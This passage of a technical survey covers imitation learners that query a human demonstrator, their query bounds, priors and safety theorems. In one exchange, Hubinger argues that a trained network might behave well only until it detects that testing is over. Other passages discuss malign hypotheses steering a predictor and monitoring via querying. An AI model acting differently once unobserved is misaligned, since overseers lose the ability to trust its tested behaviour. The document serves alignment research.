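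But a programmer who doesn't know w can't put the cutoff there. If δ is above w, the imitator deletes the true policy before the first step and the guarantee is void. If the programmer sets δ lower to be safe, each halving doubles ε/δ, unless there are grounds for lowering ε as well. Seven halvings raise the ratio from 1,024 to 131,072, and a margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty about a person's K would make it impractically large, as 1/w is. Kosoy admitted that finding values for ε and δ is not easy, though she expected any alignment method to need similar parameters.

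The rule also does not guarantee close imitation. Suppose harmless candidates with 60% of the weight give unhappy customers a voucher, while the true policy and the remaining candidates give cash. The imitator hands out vouchers without asking. Because it learns only from queries, it will do the same next time, and perhaps forever. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues would ask about this disagreement until the evidence settled it. Kosoy's rule therefore avoids some queries that would have taught the imitator to do the job as the demonstrator does.

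### Harmless candidates, harmful majorities

Kosoy assumed that a predictor is safe if it uses only candidates that are not malign. She called this plausible on the face of it but wanted a formal justification. In another comment she had called a similar assumption cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action came from a different harmless hypothesis.

A vote can produce such a sequence. Suppose three candidates each have about a third of the weight, and each checks every claim for fraud exactly once. One checks when the claim arrives, one before the decision and one before the payment. At each point, two of the three candidates skip the check. The majority leads by a third of the weight, far more than ε, so the imitator skips all three checks without asking. It can then pay an unchecked claim, which no candidate would ever do.

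Kosoy suggested assuming instead that every dangerous strategy has a long description relative to the demonstrator, meaning that a program with access to the demonstrator's policy would still need many extra bits to produce it. That would rule out elaborate schemes, but it wouldn't help at this desk, where the dangerous strategy is simply to leave out the checks.

Kosoy also assumes that querying instead of acting never makes safe behaviour unsafe. She wrote that this assumption can and should be questioned, but she kept it. It may fail, for example, when a driver suddenly has to take the wheel and reacts too late. An imitator could look a few steps ahead and warn the demonstrator early, though some warnings would be false alarms that use up the demonstrator's attention. Christiano worried about a larger failure, in which many systems that defer to humans all stop at the same time. Kosoy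 proposed starting with a single AI project that studies how to organise such a world, rather than with trillions of robots under human oversight. This postpones the problem but keeps the first system small enough for people to answer its queries.

An action also differs physically depending on whether the demonstrator or the imitator takes it, and Kosoy noted that an attacker might exploit this difference. The vote can't guard against that because it compares only predicted actions.

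### When the demonstrator acts partly at random

The halving argument works only if answers refute candidates outright, and a partly random demonstrator rarely gives such answers. Kosoy was fairly sure that random behaviour was mostly a technical complication.

Christiano expected on the order of (ε/δ)² queries, rather than ε/δ, if malign hypotheses can act through small shifts in probability, but he gave no derivation. For a ratio ε/δ of 2^10, his estimate is about a million queries instead of a thousand, and for 2^100 it is about 10^60 instead of 10^30. Cohen pointed out a different risk, which Theorem 1 also leaves open. Query probabilities can shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. An extension to random demonstrators would therefore need a proof that this sum stays finite, or a weaker guarantee like the one on the sum of cubes, and nobody in the discussion supplied either.

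The vote also takes a lot of computation. Christiano compared training a neural network to searching for the single most probable candidate, and expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time. He estimated that running enough hypotheses for the vote would multiply the computation for each prediction by ε/δ, or about a thousand for a ratio of 2^10. Kosoy thought that efficient algorithms could probably handle several plausible hypotheses, and that a search need not find all of them as long as it finds the true one. One of her ideas was to train a second model to make the opposite prediction and compare how quickly the two models train. She said she was still nowhere near a solution.

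### Uncertainty about traps

Two years before the sketch, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proved a limit for a learner that pursues rewards and can delegate individual actions to a human advisor. The learner's world contains traps, states from which it can never recover the lost reward, so it can't find out by trial which actions are safe. If one of two unfamiliar actions leads to a trap and nothing indicates which, every strategy without outside help fails in one of the two possible worlds.

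The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses, so N corresponds to 1/w. Each hypothesis describes both the world and the advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and, in every state, has a probability above a fixed number q of taking some action that is best in the long run. This requirement is mild because q can be small, which lets the advisor spend most of her time on poor but harmless actions.

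The learner discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. At regular intervals it draws one of the remaining hypotheses at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If the advisor would never take the learner's next action under at least one of the other remaining hypotheses, the action might lead to a trap, so the learner asks her to act instead.

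To limit the queries, Kosoy counted information. When the learner asks about a planned action, the hypothesis behind the plan has a probability of at least η and implies that the advisor takes the action with a probability above q. Another hypothesis, also with a probability of at least η, implies that she never takes it. Seeing what she does therefore provides, on average, information on the order of η × q. The learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of queries is at most on the order of:

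ln N / (η × q)

The numerator is logarithmic in N, but the threshold η in the denominator must shrink as N grows. The chance that the learner ever discards the true hypothesis is at most about ηN. To keep this bound at 1%, η has to be about 1/(100N), much as Cohen and colleagues need an α of w/100. The expression then becomes 100 × N × ln N / q. For 1,024 hypotheses and q = 0.1, that is about seven million, not counting an unspecified constant.

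This is roughly one factor of 1/w, compared with four in Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues. But the limit is an average over all N hypotheses, and it strictly applies to an idealised setting in which the learner gets a signal before it can discard the true hypothesis. Kosoy's version that holds whichever hypothesis is true grows roughly as N^1.5 and as the fourth root of the planning horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times longer allows ten times as many queries.

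The 2019 learner can't ignore a low-weight hypothesis just because most of the others disagree with it. It may have to query whenever any hypothesis it hasn't ruled out makes an action look like a possible trap. The 2021 sketch avoids this by assuming a limit on the weight of the malign hypotheses, an assumption the 2019 proof doesn't make.

### A pessimist with no limit on its queries

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) studied another reward-seeking learner, in a much more general world where what happens next may depend on the whole history. The learner ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until they hold a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

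To decide whether to ask, the learner samples one model of the world and one model of its human mentor from the posterior. The real mentor acts if the sampled mentor would earn more in the sampled world than the learner would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin. The real mentor also acts if every plan would earn zero in its worst case.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the query probability tends to zero, but gave no finite limit on the number of queries. They knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, except for errors in predicting the results of their own behaviour. The prior weight appears in their safety theorem instead. For any event that has never happened, the probability that the learner is the first to cause it is at most:

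(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true model of the world, which has to cover far more than one person. The number c compares this weight with that of a doomsday copy, a model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can tell the two apart, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the top models, so any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero, and the learner avoids it or asks.

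A model that matches the truth with one exception makes the imitator ask an extra question, whereas this learner is cautious because of such models. A broad list of models is useful to this learner because it includes ones that match the truth except that they predict disaster after an event nobody thought to describe.

If w is 2^-30 and the copy takes ten more bits, keeping the probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be about 10^-14, so the top models must hold all but that fraction of the posterior weight. A larger set of models can only lower the worst case, which makes the learner ask more readily, so a small w probably still means many queries. Cohen and Hutter considered the factor w less of a problem than it appears, because a period in which the mentor acts could raise the true model's weight before the learner takes over.

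### Similar situations instead of a prior

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over policies. At each step the learner faces a situation, described by n numerical features, and either acts or asks a mentor with a fixed deterministic policy. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the learner never observes that chance. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the learner's own chance.

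Their main assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues proved that this assumption is not enough in general. If the share of steps with a query goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to one, so a catastrophe becomes almost certain even though the mentor would have avoided it.

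Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each section independently. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1. A learner that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

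The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class whose VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, d, is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. If d is the VC dimension, the situations must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force the best possible learner to make. If d is the Littlestone dimension, the opponent can choose each situation exactly.

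On a finite list, neither dimension can exceed the logarithm of the list's length. For the checklist of 40 conditions, d is 40, although a learner that is not allowed to guess can need 138 billion queries. So d scales with K rather than 2^K.

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues keeps weights on a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and updates them from queries that it makes with a small fixed probability on each step. On other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights. It takes that policy's action only if the mentor has taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. A malign policy with a high weight can therefore only make the learner do what the mentor has done in a similar situation. The weights keep mistakes rare and the similarity check limits the loss from each one, so the regret goes to zero.

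The number of queries is at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), multiplied by a factor that contains d × log T and a term for how widely the situations are spread. With one feature, the random queries take up a tenth of the steps in a run of a million. With ten features, they take up about half of the steps in a run of a trillion, and halving that share requires about four trillion times as many steps. The exponential dependence is now on the number of features instead of the description length of the person.

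Local generalization also weakens the requirement behind the 1/w lower bound. If every departure from the mentor's action were a catastrophe, the learner would have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible even for a class with finite VC dimension and situations drawn from spread-out distributions. They avoided Bayesian methods because of the computation they require, but thought it premature to abandon them.

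They also left open the problem of finding a learner that earns high rewards in a world with irreversible actions and no restarts, while both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than the number of steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reports an algorithm that does this, even with infinitely many states. It too relies on a mentor and on transferring knowledge between similar states.

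| Learner | Main assumptions | What replaces 1/w | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of Cohen and colleagues | True policy on the list | Nothing: fourth power of 1/w if α = w/100 | t^(2/3) × s^(1/3) in t steps |
| Kosoy's 2021 vote | Deterministic candidates; majorities of harmless ones are safe | ε/δ | log2(1/ε) + ε/δ |
| Kosoy, 2019 | N equally likely hypotheses; advisor avoids traps | N, which equals 1/w | Order of ln N / (η × q), with η below 1/N |
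| Cohen and Hutter | True models of world and mentor on the lists | No quantity for queries; w of the world-model limits safety | None, but the query probability tends to zero |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Known policy class; similar situations allow the same action | Dimension d and number of features n | Order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), times a factor with d × log T |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Standard online-learning assumptions; transfer between similar states | No prior weight | Grows more slowly than T |

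Of these results, only the vote and the two by Plaut and his co-authors avoid depending on the weight of one exact hypothesis, but they need other outside knowledge. The vote needs a limit on the malign weight, and the 2024 algorithm needs features that place dangerously different cases far apart. Suppose a forged receipt differs from a genuine one by only 0.01 in feature distance, and paying the forged claim means certain disaster. L must then be at least 100, and the limit on regret grows in proportion to L. The algorithm doesn't need to know L, but the demonstrator's safety record applies to new cases only to the extent that the features separate the forged receipt from the genuine one.

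## Evidence on learning from recorded behaviour first

Cohen and colleagues suggest raising the prior weight w, which is simpler than replacing it. The demonstrator acts alone for the first N steps while the imitator watches, and the imitator then treats its posterior weights as a new prior. Theorem 1 holds for any prior, so it also holds from step N onwards, with the true policy's posterior weight in place of w. The benefit depends on how fast watching raises that weight.

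### How many bits each step removes

By Bayes' law, each action multiplies the true policy's weight by the probability that the true policy gave the action, divided by the weighted average of the probabilities that all the candidates gave it. In bits:

fall in K at one step = log2(probability under the true policy / average probability under all candidates)

K falls only when the candidates' combined prediction of the action is worse than the true policy's. If the two predictions match, the imitator learns nothing from the step.

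Cohen and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, half of the candidates confidently predict one action and half confidently predict another. The average probability of the demonstrator's action is then about 0.5, so observing it nearly doubles the true policy's weight and lowers K by about one bit. In the other, one candidate disagrees with the true policy at each step, a different one each time. The table shows both patterns for 1,048,576 deterministic candidates of equal prior weight, so K starts at 20.

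| Steps watched | K left if each step refutes half | K left if each step refutes one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 19.99999 |
| 20 | 0 | 19.99997 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 19.999 |
| 524,288 | 0 | 19 |
| 1,048,575 | 0 | 0 |

When each step rules out only one candidate, watching the demonstrator first saves her no work, because the imitator would have asked her at almost every step anyway. Existing recordings require no new work from her, but they help only if she answers a program's queries the same way she acted when doing the whole job herself.

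If the demonstrator acts partly at random, K can also rise for a while. In the complaints desk example, the true policy A has a weight of 0.60, so K is 0.74 bits. A payment lowers K to 0.58 bits and a refusal raises it to 1.66. Payments are nine times as likely as refusals, so K averages 0.69 bits after one action. K never rises on average, but here it falls by only about 0.05 bits.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano agreed that the imitator would first have to learn some relevant facts, but he expected the true policy's probability to stay quite low even then. If the true policy takes 100 more bits to specify than a malign hypothesis that predicts the record equally well, learning from ordinary behaviour can't bring K below about 100. Christiano thought a gap this large would be unsurprising for models of a trillion bits. For K = 100, two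 actions and α = w/100, the limit s on the sum of cubes is still about 10^128.

### Why the threshold has to be reset

Watching recorded behaviour raises w, but the threshold α stays at the value the programmers set, and α contributes three of the four factors of 1/w in s. Suppose K starts at 30, α is a hundredth of w, there are two actions, and 20 steps of halving bring K down to 10.

| Stage | Threshold α | s |
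|---|---|---|
| Before watching | about 10^-11 | about 6 × 10^43 |
| After watching, α unchanged | about 10^-11 | about 6 × 10^37 |
| After watching, α reset to a hundredth of the new weight | about 10^-5 | about 5 × 10^19 |

Resetting α therefore achieves far more than the rise in w alone, but it gives up some safety. By Theorem 2, the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most α divided by the policy's starting weight. This bound is about one in a hundred million with the old threshold and the new weight, but it returns to 1% with the new threshold.

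The programmers also cannot read the new weight off the posterior, because they don't know which candidate is true. Averaging over all the records they might have seen doesn't help. At the complaints desk, the true policy's inverse weight averaged 1.67 both before and after a query. If the true policy gives every action a positive probability, this average stays the same for any number of steps, because a few misleading records leave the true policy with a tiny weight. Averaging Theorem 2 over all records therefore gives a new threshold only the guarantee it would have had with the old w. Any better guarantee has to be about typical records.

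In the travel-agent simulation, a typical record would have been enough. By step 1000 of the published run, the true policy held about 80% of the posterior weight, so K had fallen from 19 bits to 0.3, while α was still 10^-14. If the programmers had reset α to 0.008, a hundredth of that weight, the top set would have contained only one rival, which had the wrong value for one of the third client's features. The true policy led this rival by 2 bits and needed a lead of 7 to remove it from the top set. At a third of a bit per answer, gaining the other 5 bits would have taken about 15 more queries, compared with roughly 270 in an average run with the old threshold.

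But the rival held the remaining 20% and could have been the true policy. To give it the same protection, the programmers would have needed to set α to 0.002, which would still require only a little over 20 queries. This calculation is not in the paper, and it works because none of the simulated candidates contains a rare exception.

A simplicity prior includes variants that copy a simple policy except at a single step. Once the recorded behaviour has ruled out everything except the simple policy and these variants, an α of 0.01 excludes every variant, so the imitator stops asking. If the human follows the simple policy, this saves many queries.

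But suppose the demonstrator does have an exception at step 511, where she refuses a claim that the simple policy would pay. Until then her record is identical to the simple policy's, and her policy is 25 bits longer. With α at 0.01 it is not in the top set, so the imitator pays the claim without asking. To protect her policy, α would have to be about 3 × 10^-10. A demonstrator with the exception and one without it leave the same recording up to step 510, so the programmers can't tell from the recording which threshold is right.

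### A bound on future errors, given the record

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, asked how large a predictor's remaining error can be once it has seen part of a sequence. They studied Solomonoff's universal predictor, which averages over all computable probability distributions and gives each a weight of 2^-K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the distribution μ. Before any data, the usual limit of ln(1/w) on the total expected squared error is therefore K(μ) × ln 2. After a record x of length l, they proved that, up to an additive constant:

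expected future squared error ≤ (K(μ | x) + K(l)) × ln 2

Here K(μ | x) is the conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the true distribution μ given the record x as input. The extra term K(l) is the number of bits needed to describe the record's length l.

One example is a sequence that repeats a single random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The image takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound allows millions of errors. After the first image, a short program can copy it, so K(μ | x) is close to zero and the new bound allows only a small constant number of errors from then on.

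The length term is usually small. For a record of about a million steps it is typically between 20 and 40 bits, which is negligible next to a billion. But Chernov and his co-authors showed that it can't be removed in general. In one of their examples, adapted to the complaints desk, the demonstrator pays exactly l claims and refuses all later ones. Given a record of l payments, a short program can compute from the record's length that the switch comes next, so K(μ | x) is only a few bits. But nothing in the record indicates to the universal predictor that the switch is due, so it gives the first refusal a probability of at most about 2^-K(l) and makes a large error there.

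A second bound replaces K(l) with the number of bits needed to describe the randomness deficiency, which measures how unusual the record is. The deficiency is the logarithm of the ratio between the record's probability under the universal predictor and its probability under the true distribution. For typical records it stays small however long they get. But the bound uses a stricter conditional complexity, in which a program that produces the true distribution from a record must also produce it from every longer record that begins with it. The program then can't use the record's length, so describing the demonstrator who switches after l claims takes K(l) bits again.

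Neither bound can be substituted into Theorem 1, because the imitator's top set depends on posterior weights. Chernov and colleagues point out that, for any prior, the future error is at most ln(1/posterior weight of the truth), but they warn that this weight can be very different from 2^-K(μ | x). The demonstrator who switches after l claims is an example. Given the record, her policy takes only a few bits to describe, but no observation so far favours it over "always pay", so its posterior weight is still about 2^-K(l).

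They also consider learners whose errors can grow with 2^K, as the imitator's queries can. If the predictor never sees the repeated image and is told only whether its guess was right, it may have to try almost every possible image. Seeing the image once would reduce the number of errors to a constant. In such bounds the length term, 20 to 40 bits for a million-step record, also moves into the exponent and becomes a factor between a million and a trillion. Nobody seems to have published a similar bound for the imitator, but if one held with a fourth power, 20 bits alone would contribute a factor of about 10^24.

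### Log loss as a measure of missing bits

Solomonoff's predictor can't be computed, but a language model trained on a large amount of human text can serve as a rough substitute. Researchers measure such a model by its log loss, which is log2(1/p) bits for a choice to which the model assigned probability p. The loss is zero for a choice with probability 1, one bit for a probability of 0.5, and three bits for a probability of 1/8.

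Even a perfect copy of a person's policy would have some loss, because people act partly at random. Only the loss above this minimum reflects information the model lacks about the person. For a Bayesian predictor, this excess loss equals the fall in K at each step, because both are the logarithm of the same ratio. The total excess over a record therefore can't exceed the original K, so it gives a lower limit on the original K.

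The level at which a model's loss settles can stand in for the loss of a perfect copy of the person, which nobody has. Suppose a model's loss on one person's choices falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.6 bits per choice over the first 200 choices, then levels off. Its loss over those choices averages 0.15 bits above the final level, so the model has learned about 200 × 0.15 = 30 bits about the person.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, report the largest set of such measurements. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments. On participants excluded from the training data, the resulting model, Centaur, had an average loss per response of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a collection of specialised cognitive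 models. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is standard, they correspond to 0.63, 0.84 and 0.81 bits.

Participants made about 178 choices each on average. Training on other people's records saved about 0.2 bits per choice, or about 36 bits for each new participant. The remaining loss is about 113 bits per participant, and some of that is randomness that learning can't remove. On average, Centaur can't learn more than 113 bits about a participant from a record of this length, so the record can't show whether the participant's full policy takes 200 bits or a billion.

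The comparison with cognitive models needs some caution. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants, whereas researchers typically fit these models to each person separately, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) points out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) claims that language models without Centaur's extra training can match it on one of the tasks when given suitable background material with the question. But that test covered only 300 decisions per model and estimated probabilities by repeated sampling, which is imprecise for rare choices. A choice that never appears in 100 samples could have a probability of 1 in 200 or 1 in a million, so the loss could be about 8 bits or about 20.

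Many studies also measure how well a model predicts a group, which is easier than predicting an individual. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tuned a language model on people's answers in a rule-learning task, then compared its probability for a label with the proportion of participants who chose it. Suppose 70% of people always apply a label and 30% never do. A model that gives the label a probability of 0.7 for everybody matches the group perfectly, but it still lacks an average of 0.88 bits of information about whether each person applies the label.

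### What one person's record adds

Binz and colleagues say that their collection neglects several kinds of data, including data on individual differences. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected such data from 601 people. Each person was assigned six of twelve tasks, which included gambles, learning which option pays best, and dividing money with others. The researchers trained a smaller language model, first on the data behind Centaur and then on pairs of tasks completed by the same person. They tested it on people whose data they had held back, comparing its loss when it was given no record from a source task, a stranger's record, or the person's own.

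| Kind of task | No record | Stranger's record | Own record | Bits saved per choice, own against stranger's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.03 |
| Weighing risk, size and delay of rewards | 0.889 | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.10 |
| Judging categories and quantities | 0.804 | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.01 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.125 | 1.119 | 1.065 | 0.08 |

The last column again assumes natural logarithms and treats each scored piece of text as one choice. Even a stranger's record lowers the loss a little, so part of the benefit of a record does not depend on whose it is. The fairest measure of personal information is therefore the difference in loss between using the person's own record and using a stranger's.

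Participants made about 74 choices per task, so using a person's own record saved from less than one bit to about seven bits over a whole task. This saving is in addition to what the model learned from that person's earlier choices in the same task.

Records from familiar tasks were less reliable for predicting behaviour on new ones. When Asano and colleagues left a task out of the second round of training, that round improved the model's predictions on nine of the twelve tasks and made them slightly worse on three.

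### Why a low loss does not supply w

A trained network gives only one probability for each action, without the weighted candidates whose disagreement could prompt a query. A probability of 0.81 for paying a claim might combine very different possibilities, like the average of candidates A, B and C, or it might reflect certainty that the demonstrator pays 81% of such claims. There is reason to ask only in the first case, but the network's output is the same in both.

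Rare errors are also hard to detect from an average loss. Suppose that at one step in ten million a network divides its probability equally between the right action and a disastrous one. This adds one bit of loss at that step, but only a ten-millionth of a bit to the average loss per step. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on about 993,000 responses, and a test of that size would have about a 90% chance of containing no such step.

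Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger raised a related objection in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, arguing that developers will always prefer a more efficient method to true Bayesian learning, however much computing power they have. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a single network step by step to reduce its errors. Hubinger thought that if this amounts to finding the most probable candidate, it would be very difficult to turn it into a method that finds the N most probable.

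Kosoy replied that there is no sharp divide between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, because any effective learning algorithm should behave roughly like a Bayesian one with some rich prior. If gradient descent finds the most probable candidate, running it from several random starting points, or adding noise, could plausibly produce something like the N most probable candidates. She also suggested measuring confidence with a neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation of very wide networks that gives a range of predictions instead of one.

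Hubinger answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, and that the variation between them probably shrinks as they get larger. This matters for safety because networks that make the same errors can all miss the same danger. If each of ten networks has a 10% chance of missing a certain danger, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all make the same errors. The group would also have to be very large to replace the imitator's top set. Even if recordings had reduced K to 10 bits, a threshold of w/100 would allow up to about 100,000 candidates.

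Cohen preferred to look for learning algorithms with proven error bounds, which ordinary neural networks lack. He mentioned gated linear networks as a possible building block, though Hubinger was not sure they would help.

Kosoy then proposed a method that needs only one network. Developers would train it on many artificial environments drawn from a simplicity prior. The network could learn when to query by earning a small reward for a prediction that doesn't overstate the probability of any outcome, losing reward for a serious overstatement, and getting nothing for a query.

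Hubinger objected that training with a reward does not guarantee a network that pursues the reward. He valued the original design because the true model always has to approve. Kosoy replied that developers could test the network. If it behaved well in n artificial environments, each as long as its real task, its chance of failing at that task would be on the order of 1/n.

But a network might behave well only until it detected that the tests were over. Hubinger thought it was probably impossible to keep any competitive network from detecting this, since text from the internet would reveal such things as the current year. Kosoy answered that her network would see only artificial data during training. If the real environment came from the same prior, nothing would distinguish it from a test. She therefore saw the disagreement as more about realizability, which Cohen and his co-authors also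 assume, than about neural networks.

Kosoy explained that if the real environment is treated as a draw from the prior, the resulting bounds scale with that environment's prior probability, so the prior weight matters again. A network that fails in one environment in n, averaged over the prior, could still be certain to fail in any particular environment whose prior probability is below 1/n. Developers would need more than 1/w tests to rule this out for an environment with prior probability w.

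## Proposals for a better prior

Recordings raise the true policy's weight as the data come in, while a better prior would give it more weight from the start. But all the weights must sum to one, so if a list contains 2^K policies, their average weight cannot exceed 2^-K, and giving one person's policy more weight means giving other policies less. A prior therefore shortens the descriptions of people's policies only if it contains knowledge about which policies people have.

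### Matching the prior to the population

Suppose the demonstrators at complaints desks have only eight different policies. Half of them have the first policy, a quarter the second, an eighth the third and a sixteenth the fourth. Each of the other four policies is held by one demonstrator in 64. If the prior gives all eight policies equal weight, K is 3 bits for everyone. If the weights match the shares, K ranges from 1 bit for the most common policy to 6 bits for the four rarest, and averages 2 bits over all demonstrators. No prior gives a lower average. The minimum always equals the entropy of the population, which is the average of log2(1/share) over its members.

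However, the imitator's query limits grow with powers of 1/w, so the prior with the lowest average K can give poor limits. The averages in this table come from simple arithmetic, not published results. The last column shows how s grows if α is a hundredth of w.

| Prior | Average K | Average 1/w | Average 1/w⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.0 | 8 | 4,096 |
| Weights equal to the shares | 2.0 | 8 | about 1,050,000 |
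| Weights proportional to the fifth root of the shares | 2.6 | 6.2 | about 2,070 |
| Shares assigned in reverse order | 5.8 | about 60 | about 16 million |

Matching the weights to the policies' shares makes the average of 1/w⁴ about 250 times larger than equal weights do. The four rarest policies cause this, because each now has a weight of 1/64, and 64⁴ is about 17 million. To keep the average low, a designer should favour the common policies only slightly. Weights proportional to the fifth root of the shares give the lowest average, but it is still about half the average under equal weights.

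An ideal prior for imitating real people would list the exact policy of everyone alive. With about eight billion people and equal weights, K would be 33 bits instead of a billion. Nobody could compile this list, though training on other people's recordings is a small step towards it. Even with the complete list, s would be about 3 × 10^47 for two actions and α = w/100, so no realistic prior can make Theorem 1's limit practical by itself. The actual number of queries could range from about 33, if every answer halved the list, to eight billion, if every answer removed one person.

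### Fast programs

Cohen and colleagues give a list of linear-time programs as an example. Their imitator is computable with this list but would not be with a list of all programs. They call the restriction marginally more practical and do not claim that it solves the general problem of choosing a prior.

Restricting the prior to fast programs saves few bits. Suppose the shortest fast program, perhaps "always pay", takes 20 bits. Fast programs hold at least 2^-20 of the original weight, so deleting the slow ones and rescaling multiplies each remaining weight by at most 2^20. K falls from a billion to 999,999,980 at best. It can also rise, because the shortest program for a policy may be slow. For example, a short program can find the best chess move by searching every continuation, but a fast program that always finds it would probably need a lot of stored knowledge.

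*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) studies priors that keep slow programs but give them less weight. Its own version divides the usual weight by the running time, so a program of L bits that takes t steps has a weight of 2^-L / t. Doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program, and a trillion steps reduce it as much as adding 40 bits. This reduction is tiny compared with that from a billion bits of length, but it multiplies a limit that grows with 1/w⁴ by 10^48.

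Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior penalizes long programs more heavily. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, it gives a program of length L and running time t a weight of 2^-2L / t, so each bit of length counts twice. If an imitator weighted its candidates this way, a billion-bit policy would have a K of about two billion.

Filan and colleagues prove guarantees for predictors that average over all programs. If a polynomial-time program can compute a deterministic sequence, their predictor makes at most on the order of log n errors in the first n steps. The limit for Solomonoff's predictor does not grow with n. The extra errors come from taking computation time into account, because longer sequences take longer to compute. For partly random sequences, their predictor's expected loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor by at most on the order of √(n log n). They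 could not prove a useful limit of this kind for Schmidhuber's prior, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to imitate people.

Accounting for running time in the prior doesn't make the predictor itself fast. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, a polynomial-time program could run it and always output the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor should make only about log n errors on this sequence, but it would be wrong every time, so neither speed prior can be computed in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues found a method for computing their own prior that takes doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

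A speed prior does not remove the variants that copy a policy at every step except step k. It might do more against malign hypotheses that simulate a whole civilisation, but participants in the forum discussion *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* disagree. One argued that such hypotheses need a gap between the computing power required to use a prior and that required to understand it well enough to control it. Another replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ widely in efficiency. If the gap is wide, beings with little computing time could still steer the predictions despite a speed prior's penalty on time.

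### Policies built from independent parts

Knowing a policy's structure can save far more queries than penalizing running time does. The travel-agent list has 12 independent parts with three options each, so it contains 531,441 candidates. The candidates' answers were partly random, but the saving is easiest to see when answers are deterministic.

Suppose each option is deterministic, and every answer separately shows the output of each part involved. The imitator asks only when two surviving candidates predict different answers, so at least one part must still have two options that disagree. The answer then rules out at least one wrong option, along with every candidate that contains it. The first such removal deletes 177,147 candidates, a third of the list. The 12 parts have two wrong options each, 24 in total, so the imitator asks at most 24 times. With the worst list of the same length,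 it could ask 531,440 times.

In general, n parts with m options each give m^n candidates but need at most n × (m − 1) queries. K is n × log2 m, so for a fixed m this limit grows in proportion to K rather than 2^K. A billion yes-or-no parts would need at most a billion queries, and fewer if one answer determines several parts.

This reduction in queries disappears if the demonstrator's answers do not give information about each part separately. The checklist of 40 conditions also has independent parts, but a refusal does not show which missing condition caused it, so a learner that must never err can need 138 billion queries. If the demonstrator named every missing condition that mattered each time she refused, 40 queries would be enough.

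A list this regular may also leave out the true policy. Suppose the travel agent says yes to a feature from Monday to Friday and no at weekends, and requests arrive evenly through the week. The list has only three options for the feature, which give a yes a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and none of them describes her. Her first no rules out 1. She says yes five times in seven, so 2/3 gains an average of three sevenths of a bit per answer over 1/3, which eventually drops out of the top set. The imitator then stops asking about this feature, because all the remaining candidates give a yes the same probability. On Saturdays it says yes two times in three, although the agent never would.

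A designer could hedge by giving half the weight to the regular list and half to a much broader one. This adds only one bit to the description of each regular policy. But the broad list brings back candidates with rare exceptions, and the limit of 24 queries no longer holds.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism relaxes the assumption of realizability in a different way, by letting one hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the host, Daniel Filan, gave an example that Kosoy confirmed, in which a Bayesian predictor is sure that each odd-numbered bit in a sequence is equally likely to be zero or one. If only a third of those bits are ones, the predictor's prior excludes the truth, but a set of distributions can still include it.

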